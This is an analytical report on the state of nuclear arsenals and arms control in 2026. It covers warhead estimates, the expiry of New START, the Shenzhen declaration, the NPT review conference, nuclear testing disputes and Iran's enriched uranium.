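Analysts disagree about whether the projections are too low or too high. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, published by a hawkish US think tank, argues that the Pentagon has a record of underestimating the growth of China's arsenal. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling senators in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours reductions, holds that visible construction has biased projections upwards. Each side has some evidence. China's arsenal did grow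 faster than most people expected at the start of the decade, but the Pentagon has not repeated its forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035 since its 2022 report.

Sources also disagree about how many of China's silos now hold missiles. The Pentagon judged in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100. Korda's team, working from commercial images, had not found enough evidence to confirm this, although he allows that the Pentagon may have other intelligence. SIPRI's press release described "hundreds" of loaded missiles, but its yearbook chapter, which is the safer source, reports the Pentagon's lower figure. Launcher counts can include empty silos and missiles without warheads, neither of which can deliver a nuclear strike.

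China has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States, but even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of either country's stockpile of usable weapons. The build-up also extends to sea. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first test of that missile type at its maximum range.

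### Russia and the United States

Russia and the United States are replacing nearly every part of their arsenals, and both are behind schedule. The American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. Minuteman III, the missile it is meant to replace, will therefore stay in service until at least 2050 rather than the mid-2030s. The first of the new Columbia-class submarines is about 17 months late and will not go on patrol before 2031.

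Russia is closer to finishing its replacement of Soviet-era weapons, but its new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years late. Most of its test launches have failed, and one in 2025 badly damaged the launch site. Sanctions, weak industrial performance and the demands of the war in Ukraine have slowed the programme. Ukrainian drone attacks in 2025 also reduced Russia's bomber fleet from around 67 to about 60.

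These delays have little effect on the number of warheads, because the old weapons stay in service until the new ones arrive. Loading warheads from storage onto existing missiles could increase the number deployed much faster. Each of America's 400 deployed ICBMs carries one warhead, but the stockpile contains 800 for them. Its submarines carry about 970 of the 1,895 warheads assigned to their missiles.

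SIPRI expects both Russia and the United States to deploy more warheads. Russia's increase would come mainly from newer missiles that carry more warheads each. The United States could also reopen empty launchers or add shorter-range weapons. A planned nuclear cruise missile for the US Navy could bring the first significant growth in the American stockpile since 1996, depending on which warhead the government chooses.

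### The smaller arsenals

Britain's 225 warheads include some retired ones that it has not dismantled and will probably bring back into service. In 2021 the government raised its ceiling to 260, and because it does not publish the size of its stockpile, outsiders will struggle to tell when it grows. The submarine fleet is under strain. The first replacement boat, due in 2028, will now arrive in the early 2030s, and patrols reportedly last 150 to 200 days, up from 60 to 70 in the 1970s. Britain has not successfully test-launched a Trident missile in more than a decade.

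France's total in SIPRI's table rose from 290 to 370 between 2025 and 2026 because SIPRI added 80 retired warheads it had not listed before, not because France built more. The stockpile will grow, since President Macron announced in March 2026 that he had ordered more warheads. He also ended publication of the stockpile's size, so outsiders may never learn how many were added.

India is developing longer-range missiles that can reach all of China, and it now operates three submarines that can carry nuclear missiles. SIPRI listed deployed Indian warheads for the first time this year, about 12 on a single submarine that may occasionally go on patrol. Pakistan's stockpile appears unchanged at about 170 warheads, but it keeps accumulating fissile material and testing new missiles, so SIPRI expects growth over the next decade. Both countries want missiles that carry several warheads. India recently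 fielded one, while Pakistan's has succeeded in only a few tests.

Among the growing arsenals, North Korea's is the most uncertain in size. SIPRI estimates 60 assembled warheads, and South Korea puts the number at 80 to 120, according to LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026). Part of the gap may arise because one count covers finished weapons and the other covers weapons that could be made from the available material. Estimates of the country's highly enriched uranium run from 330 to 1,860 kilograms, a range wide enough to fit either figure. They are more useful for judging the trend, which is upward, than for counting warheads. The estimate for Israel has stayed at about 90 warheads. Construction near its ageing reactor at Dimona intensified in 2025, possibly for a new reactor, but the government has not disclosed the purpose.

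### Two misreadings of the 2026 figures

SIPRI's figure for deployed warheads rose by 100 between January 2025 and January 2026, and several news outlets presented this as a build-up. NDTV Profit's *Russia Beats US In Nuclear Warhead Race* (2026) said that Russia had overtaken the United States. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees 'concerning' rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026) said that the number had "swelled significantly". LB.ua reported that Russia had increased its deployed warheads for the fourth year in a row.

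Russia accounts for 78 of the 100 additional warheads, India for 12 and China for 10. Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian increase mainly to a change in their estimate of what Russia had already deployed, so many of the 78 may have been on missiles a year earlier. Some of the increase could be real, because they also saw Russia adding and upgrading launchers, but they do not say how much. Russia's lead over the United States is 26 warheads, which is smaller than the increase of 78 that produced it.

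The stockpile figures need the same correction. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 warheads added worldwide, and SIPRI attributes most of those to a separate reassessment of Russia's non-strategic weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for battlefields and regional targets. Without Russia, the number of usable warheads still rose by about 40, less than a third of the published increase, and all of that growth was in China, India and North Korea. SIPRI's press release describes the Russian and American stockpiles as relatively stable in 2025.

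The other misreading comes from comparing estimates made by different sources. SIPRI estimated that Russia had 4,309 warheads in January 2025. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that it had approximately 4,600. Putting the two figures in one series would suggest that Russia had added nearly 300 warheads in little more than a year.

SIPRI's figure for January 2026 is about 4,400, and the remaining gap of 200 comes from the shorter-range, non-strategic warheads. Correll said that 2,600 of the warheads were for strategic forces, which leaves about 2,000 non-strategic ones, while SIPRI counts 2,606 strategic warheads and 1,794 non-strategic. Treaty declarations helped in counting the long-range strategic weapons, but Russia normally keeps the non-strategic ones in storage, and their launchers can also fire conventional warheads.

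Correll has access to secret intelligence that Kristensen and Korda lack, but only they can show how they built their figure. The public evidence does not settle which estimate is closer to the true number, but it weighs against a rapid build-up, since the US State Department reported that same month that it saw no sign of a large-scale increase in Russian non-strategic warheads. A difference of under 5% between two estimates is ordinary uncertainty and is not evidence of a trend.

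### The counts that bear on risk

The number of warheads on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, affects the risk of accidental war more than the total number does.

China's alert practices therefore deserve more attention than its 20 additional warheads. For decades it stored warheads apart from missiles, which gave its leaders time to think. SIPRI now estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that up to 34 warheads may be deployed. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. It also reports that Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China still says it would never use nuclear weapons first.

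The number of warheads on each missile can matter as much as the number of missiles. Russia's 40 oldest heavy missiles can carry 400 warheads, and America's 400 ICBMs also carry 400. An attacker aiming two warheads at every silo would need 800 to destroy the American missiles but only 80 to destroy the Russian ones. Russia therefore has a stronger reason to fire these missiles early in a crisis, even though the warhead totals are the same. The United States reduced its ICBMs to one warhead each, and adding more now would increase its firepower but also make the missiles more attractive targets.

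Counts of missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead understate the problem these missiles create. Five states field them. Only about 100 of China's 300 DF-26 launchers may have a nuclear role, but an enemy trying to strike the other 200 could not be confident of telling them apart from the nuclear ones. Russia has fired several types of these missiles at Ukraine, including the Kh-101 cruise missile, which has a nuclear version, the Kh-102 (Kristensen, 2026). In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to avoid escalation, but Pakistan's commanders had to judge the purpose of the strikes while they were under way.

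Totals also don't show how much of an arsenal would survive a first strike. Britain has 225 warheads, but it relies on the roughly 40 aboard its one submarine at sea to guarantee retaliation. Russia's bombers proved vulnerable to cheap drones, so a count of the weapons assigned to them overstates what would be left after an attack. China is adding missiles on submarines and trucks, which would let its leaders wait until after an attack to decide whether to retaliate, but it is also adding missiles in fixed silos tied to a warning system, which would press them to decide within minutes.

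## Checking which arms control limits still hold

Until February 2026, New START limited how many of their stored warheads the United States and Russia could put back on missiles. To judge how far any such agreement still works, it helps to ask whether it sets a legal limit, whether anyone can check compliance, whether the parties keep to it, and whether they still talk to each other. Agreements often meet some of these conditions but not others. Russia kept roughly to New START's limits for three years after it stopped cooperating with checks, and nearly every government observes a ban on nuclear tests that has never entered into force.

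| Agreement | Legal limit in December 2026 | Checks | Do the parties keep to it? | Do they still talk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian long-range weapons) | None since 5 February | Satellites only | No publicly confirmed growth beyond the old limits | Military contacts, but no negotiations |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ban on new nuclear-armed states, no cap on existing arsenals | Inspectors visit members without nuclear weapons | Mostly, though members dispute the record on disarmament | Yes, but three review conferences in a row have failed |
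| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Not in force | More than 300 monitoring stations, no on-site inspections | No announced test since 2017, but the US alleges secret ones | Yes, quietly |
| US-Russian missile launch notices (1988) | Duty to give notice, no cap | Satellites detect launches | Yes | Yes, through permanent centres |

### New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers, and to own no more than 800 launchers and bombers in all, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *The Aftermath*. The limit of 800 made it harder to keep empty launchers ready for a sudden expansion. The treaty did not limit stored warheads or shorter-range weapons.

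Under the treaty, each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, quotes the US reasoning that bombers pose no threat of a surprise first strike and seldom carry nuclear weapons day to day. This rule explains how the United States could have about 1,770 deployed warheads under a limit of 1,550. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) puts roughly 1,370 of them on missiles, 300 at bomber bases and 100 at air bases in Europe. Counting each of the 43 deployed bombers as one warhead, the total under the treaty's rules was about 1,413.

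Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a missile. *New START at a Glance*, by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, says the visits were meant to deter either side from loading more warheads than it had declared. The two governments also exchanged recordings from up to five missile tests a year and watched each other by satellite. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States stopped in response.

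Russia also had an older complaint, that the United States met the limit of 800 only by no longer counting 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers that it described as converted. Russia said this left the Americans 101 over, according to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), an explainer from Russian state media. Recent events give the complaint some weight because they show that the tube closures were reversible, though not quickly. The United States had closed four tubes on each of its 14 submarines, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for reopening them after 1 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects opposition inside the government and thinks the work could take months or years.

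Even without inspections, the US State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. The department added in its 2024 report that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of that year and may have exceeded it slightly at times. Outside estimates are not precise enough to settle the question. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia had about 1,596 warheads on its missiles in January 2026, which is above the 1,550 limit even before counting bombers. The excess is about 3%, well within their margin of error, so it is not evidence of a breach.

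### The offer to keep the limits

New START allowed an extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for one more year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Washington needed only to announce that it would not exceed the limits. Donald Trump told a reporter that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but he did not accept it.

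On 5 February 2026, hours after New START expired, Trump called it badly negotiated and "grossly violated" and asked for a new treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But when a reporter asked whether the United States and Russia had agreed to keep the old terms during negotiations, the White House spokeswoman replied "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). It is safer to assume that there was no deal.

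Russia's Foreign Ministry declared that neither party is bound by the treaty any longer, including its core limits, CBS News reported in *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Russia then decided to stay within the old limit on deployed warheads, according to *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* in the Italian newspaper il Giornale. This is a political promise that Russia can withdraw at any time.

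Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, defended letting the New START limits expire. He argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", and pointed to China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which the treaty left out (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). If the United States must deter Russia and China at once, a ceiling agreed when China had a few hundred warheads may be too low. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told senators that keeping the limits for one more year would not interfere with any American response to China and would prevent a rapid Russian expansion, according to TWZ, a US defence news site. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, instead blamed the expiry on Washington's readiness to use its spare capacity to load more warheads (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended*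 (2026)).

Gottemoeller's argument about that single year is stronger, because most of what the United States could have done in that time was either already allowed under the treaty or slow to carry out.

### How many stored warheads each side could load

Knox used the Federation's 2025 estimates to calculate how far each side could expand with the weapons it already has. Knox works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which, like the Federation, favours arms control.

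| Force | Deployed warheads | Possible maximum | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bombers | 300 | 780 | Weeks |
| US submarines | 970 | 1,920 | About six months |
| US land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | Several years |
| Russian bombers | 200 | 586 | Weeks |
| Russian submarines | 640 | 992 | Months |
| Russian land-based missiles | 878 | 1,254 | Years |

At these maximums, the United States would deploy about 3,500 long-range warheads, a little more than double its present number. Russia would deploy about 2,832, an increase of roughly 65%.

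The treaty never prevented the fastest of these increases. It counted each bomber as one warhead, so the United States could have moved another 480 weapons to its bomber bases at any time without breaking it. The United States could also have added about 137 warheads to its missiles before reaching the limit of 1,550. Of the 1,830 extra warheads in Knox's calculation, the treaty therefore ruled out about 1,200, nearly all on missiles that would take months or years to load.

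The maximum for submarines is also unrealistic. A crew cannot fire fewer than eight warheads from a missile loaded with eight, and the Federation thinks planners would want to keep the option of firing fewer. It expects an increase of 400 to 500 warheads on American submarines, about half of Knox's figure, and 200 to 300 on Russian ones. With bombers added, the United States might deploy roughly 900 to 1,000 more warheads in about a year if it tried, and Russia 600 to 700.

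Over a longer period, Russia might do better. Knox cites analysts who think it could add thousands of warheads, because its factories can reportedly process that many a year. The war in Ukraine may have reduced their capacity, however. The United States has struggled to restore production of plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads. Congress required a capacity of 80 pits a year by 2030, and officials now admit they will miss that date.

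Since February the United States has publicly prepared to load more warheads. The Air Force said that, if ordered, it could put several warheads on its Minuteman III missiles and make every B-52 able to carry nuclear weapons (TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*). On 3 March it tested a Minuteman III with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads (Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*). This does not prove that either country has begun loading more warheads, and commercial satellites would probably miss it if one had.

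### The dispute over including China

The United States wants any new treaty to cover China. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called arms control without China impossible. China replied in February that its forces were on a totally different scale from those of the United States and Russia and that it would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". Russia says that if a treaty covers China's weapons, it should also cover those of Britain and France, which are American allies.

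China has reasons beyond bargaining for its refusal. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an article on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, points out that a freeze would lock in a stockpile several times smaller than either rival's. It also argues that secrecy is part of China's deterrent. A state that promises never to use nuclear weapons first depends on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and declaring how many weapons it has, and where, would help an enemy destroy them. On this view, inspections would weaken China's deterrent in a way that they would not weaken that of a country with thousands of warheads. The argument becomes weaker as China's arsenal grows and more of its missiles are based at sea.

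Beijing also wants limits on American missile defence. In a joint statement of May 2025, China and Russia criticised Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a global missile shield, as a threat to the balance between offence and defence (Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*). A shield that could stop a few dozen missiles would matter far more to China than to Russia if only a few dozen Chinese missiles survived a first strike. The Federation suggests that Washington could, for example, trade the most ambitious parts of Golden Dome for Chinese concessions.

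Political disputes have also interrupted talks. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They issued a short text, which Global Times published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. The fourth repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

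The declaration gives no date for the dialogue and no mechanism for holding it, sets no ceilings and requires no inspections. China made no separate commitment on its arsenal, testing or the use of AI in nuclear systems. Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

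Most of the wording is old. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the same three countries repeated it with Britain and France in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the 2022 statement went further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal.

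The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observes that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's traditional condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission may mean nothing, since that same morning Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Such a cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still more than two and a half times China's present number.

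Portal Obronny wrongly reports that Putin offered in Shenzhen to keep the New START limits. He had made the offer fourteen months earlier. By December 2026, Washington had not begun formal negotiations with Russia or China.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes modest ways to give the dialogue content. The three could agree to warn one another before missile launches. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily warned the United States before its Pacific tests of 2024 and 2026. China could also open a round-the-clock communications centre like those in Washington and Moscow. More ambitiously, all three could voluntarily promise to stay under New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably remain below that limit even if it filled every launcher it has.

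### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty still binds about 190 states. Most members forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and in return may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The five recognised nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

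One half of this bargain is easier to enforce than the other. Inspectors can measure a member's uranium and report if some is missing, but nobody inspects whether members negotiate in good faith, and the treaty sets no deadline or numerical target to judge that by.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years and normally try to adopt a final document by consensus. The conference of 27 April to 22 May 2026 ended without one, as did those of 2015 and 2022. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone refused wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops had occupied. In 2026 a paragraph on Iran was still in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on.

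Under a consensus rule, delegations will almost inevitably disagree about who was to blame, since one that insists on a paragraph and one that refuses it can each call the other the obstacle. The dispute over wording also reflects an older one. Governments that want the conference to condemn Iran see cheating by members without nuclear weapons as the main danger to the treaty, while many states without the weapons say the nuclear powers broke the bargain first by failing to disarm. The disputed paragraph cannot explain why all three conferences failed, because each failed over a different subject and different countries objected.

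The treaty stays in force when its members fail to agree on a final document, because its obligations and inspections have never depended on one. Over time, though, these failures make it easier for a government that wants to leave to argue that the other side has abandoned the bargain.

The five recognised nuclear powers have consulted one another since 2010 through the P5 process, which has produced no tangible result on disarmament. France, which chairs the process, proposed in April that they discuss a halt to producing weapons material, the test ban and a new security framework. Officials met privately in New York in the week of 5 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), and none of the five governments has publicly described the outcome.

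### Nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel signed but never ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has 179 parties. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, but fewer than twelve in the past thirty years. The latest announced test was North Korea's in 2017.

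The major powers are therefore restrained by a voluntary moratorium, which each can end at any time. International lawyers generally hold that a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose, so the United States and China have some obligation, though a weaker one than full parties would have.

On 30 October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. Putin asked his officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering underground explosions, which the United States last conducted in 1992 (summarised in Russian in Mail.ru's *NYT*). No explosive test had followed by December.

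The American justification is that other countries are already cheating. US officials say China set off a nuclear explosion equal to about 10 tons of TNT in June 2020, and repeat an older, contested claim that Russia has held secret tests. Both countries deny the accusations. DiNanno says China hid its tests by decoupling, which means exploding a small device in a large underground cavity or a strong steel container so that much less of the shock reaches the rock. According to Mail.ru, this weakens the seismic signal by a factor of 70 to 100.

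The international monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons, according to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The alleged Chinese test was fifty times smaller, so the network's failure to confirm it is not evidence either way. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which could help, but only after it enters into force. It has not done so, partly because the United States has refused to ratify it.

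The United States is trying to close this gap in other ways. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives meant to help the country recognise hidden nuclear tests. In quiet talks with China in 2026, American officials proposed radiation and seismic sensors and advance notice of missile launches. CNN reported that China had suggested reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it.

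At the UN on 8 October, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that nobody can verify a ban on nuclear explosions of every size. His delegation had advertised the event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion". He is right that very small explosions can escape detection, but that doesn't make the ban useless, because larger tests would teach weapon designers far more and are hard to hide. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China would probably learn more from a general return to testing.

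### Agreements that have lapsed and agreements that survive

New START was the last of several agreements to end. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2019 it left the treaty banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, after accusing Russia of deploying one. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, and Russia followed the next year.

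The agreements that still hold mostly serve to prevent misunderstandings. The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches, and their risk reduction centres operate day and night. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to reassure Russia that the heightened American alert was not directed at it. On the day New START expired, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to resume high-level contacts, which they had suspended in 2021. China has far fewer such arrangements with Russia and almost none with the United States. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water also remains in force, as does the 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

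The 1972 convention on biological weapons bans them for every party, but it has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections before the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### Do treaties restrain arsenals?

The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, writes in *After the New START Treaty* that the treaty reduced American and Russian long-range forces to levels not seen since the 1960s. Sceptics reply that governments sign limits they already intend to meet. In 2023, Republican members of the House Armed Services Committee argued that unenforceable agreements do nothing for American security.

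There is a good deal of historical evidence for the sceptics' view. Much of the reduction in warheads came around the end of the Cold War, when both governments wanted fewer, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons without a treaty. No treaty has ever limited Russia's remaining shorter-range weapons, yet the large increase that American officials predicted in 2020 has not happened. China also kept a small arsenal for decades without a treaty limiting it. The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to judge for the same reason, since most of its members have never tried to build a bomb and might have abstained without it.

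One way to test the claim is to look for limits that forced a government to give something up. The United States has about 280 open submarine tubes, 450 missile silos and 60 nuclear-capable bombers, for a total of 790 under a limit of 800. The total would be 887 if it had not converted 56 tubes and 41 bombers. The treaty therefore led it to give up nearly a hundred launchers, and Congress began paying to recover some of them as soon as the treaty's end was near. The warhead limit did not force the United States to give up any warheads, because it was already more than 130 below that limit.

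Russia, by contrast, had only 527 deployed missiles and bombers in 2018, far below the permitted 700, because it could not afford more or did not want them. But it came close to the warhead limit in 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks it had put fewer warheads on several types of missile to comply. So New START restrained both countries in different ways, though modestly compared with their stockpiles of around 4,000 warheads each.

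The treaty's expiry offers another test of whether its limits mattered. If they did, deployed forces should now grow. In the ten months after it expired, the United States prepared to load more warheads and Russia promised restraint, but there was no confirmed loading. This is only weak evidence that the limits didn't matter, because most of the loading would take longer than ten months. Both countries also planned their new missiles and submarines around the old limits, and changing those plans would take years.

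Treaties also supply information, which is useful even when the limits only match what governments already want. When Russia declared its forces and admitted inspectors, American planners could prepare for a known number of warheads. Without those declarations, both countries have more reason to assume the worst. The Federation has proposed a partial substitute in which states would agree to help each other's satellites count missile launchers and bombers, without inspectors on the ground. That method could check a shared limit of 700 missiles and bombers, including China's, but it could not show how many warheads each missile carries, which is where the United States and Russia have the most room to expand.

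## Judging which further states may acquire nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot physically stop a government from building a bomb. A state is likely to acquire one only if it has the material and skills, its leaders have a strong motive, and they expect to evade inspections and withstand pressure from allies and the threat of attack. Japan has more of the necessary material than almost any other state without nuclear weapons, yet few specialists expect it to build a bomb. Iran has a much stronger motive than Japan, though its industry is much weaker.

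| State | Material and skills | Main motive | Main restraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Uranium enriched up to 60%, condition of its plants unknown | Attacks by Israel and the United States | Threat of further attack |
| Japan | Enrichment plant and a large plutonium stock | China and North Korea | US alliance, public opinion, inspections |
| South Korea | Advanced reactor industry, no enrichment | North Korea | US alliance, dependence on trade |
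| Germany | Commercial enrichment plant | Russia, doubts about the United States | NATO, a 1990 treaty commitment |
| Poland | No enrichment | Russia, doubts about the United States | NATO |
| Turkey | No enrichment, Russian-built power station | Regional rivalry, prestige | NATO, economic cost |
| Saudi Arabia | No enrichment | Iran | Ties with the United States, lack of skills |

### Latency, inspections and withdrawal

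Nuclear latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons without yet having them, varies in degree. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons usually need about 90%. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Building a usable weapon takes longer, and news reports often confuse the two periods.

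A latent state may get some of the benefits of a bomb without building one, because rivals know it could. It may also provoke an attack, since rivals have a reason to strike before it has a weapon.

IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, are meant to reveal any move from latency to a weapon. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. This works well for declared material but poorly for secret sites, so the agency developed an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. A separate rule requires governments to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. Iran stopped applying both the protocol and this rule in February 2021.

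Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Since the standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as membership, a state could accumulate material under inspection and then leave. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it claimed that it had to wait only one more day to leave, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

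### Iran's uranium and the strikes of 2025

Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement with six powers, in return for sanctions relief. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

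The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. Iran also had 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium in the same chemical form. By an IAEA yardstick, the 60% stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that this doesn't mean Iran has a weapon, PBS reported.

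On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates this finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes. The IAEA's report gives the earlier date, so the breach came before the strikes.

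Israel began attacking Iran the day after the board's vote and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. The agency believes the attacks affected seven facilities that had contained nuclear material, but it could not establish what happened to the material.

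Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know its exact location or whether it held any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

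### The war of 2026 and the loss of inspections

Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, though it later allowed visits to some undamaged sites. In September, Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume at the other sites. The board passed another resolution against Iran on 20 November, and Iran declared the agreement void the same day. In February 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium.

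The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. A ceasefire followed in April. In June, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

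That agreement soon collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz, and talks were still deadlocked on 1 December (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). The dispute over the uranium may be easier to settle than the one over the strait. Iran's security chief insists that the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*), but diluting it inside Iran would meet that condition. Someone would still have to verify that Iran had diluted all of it.

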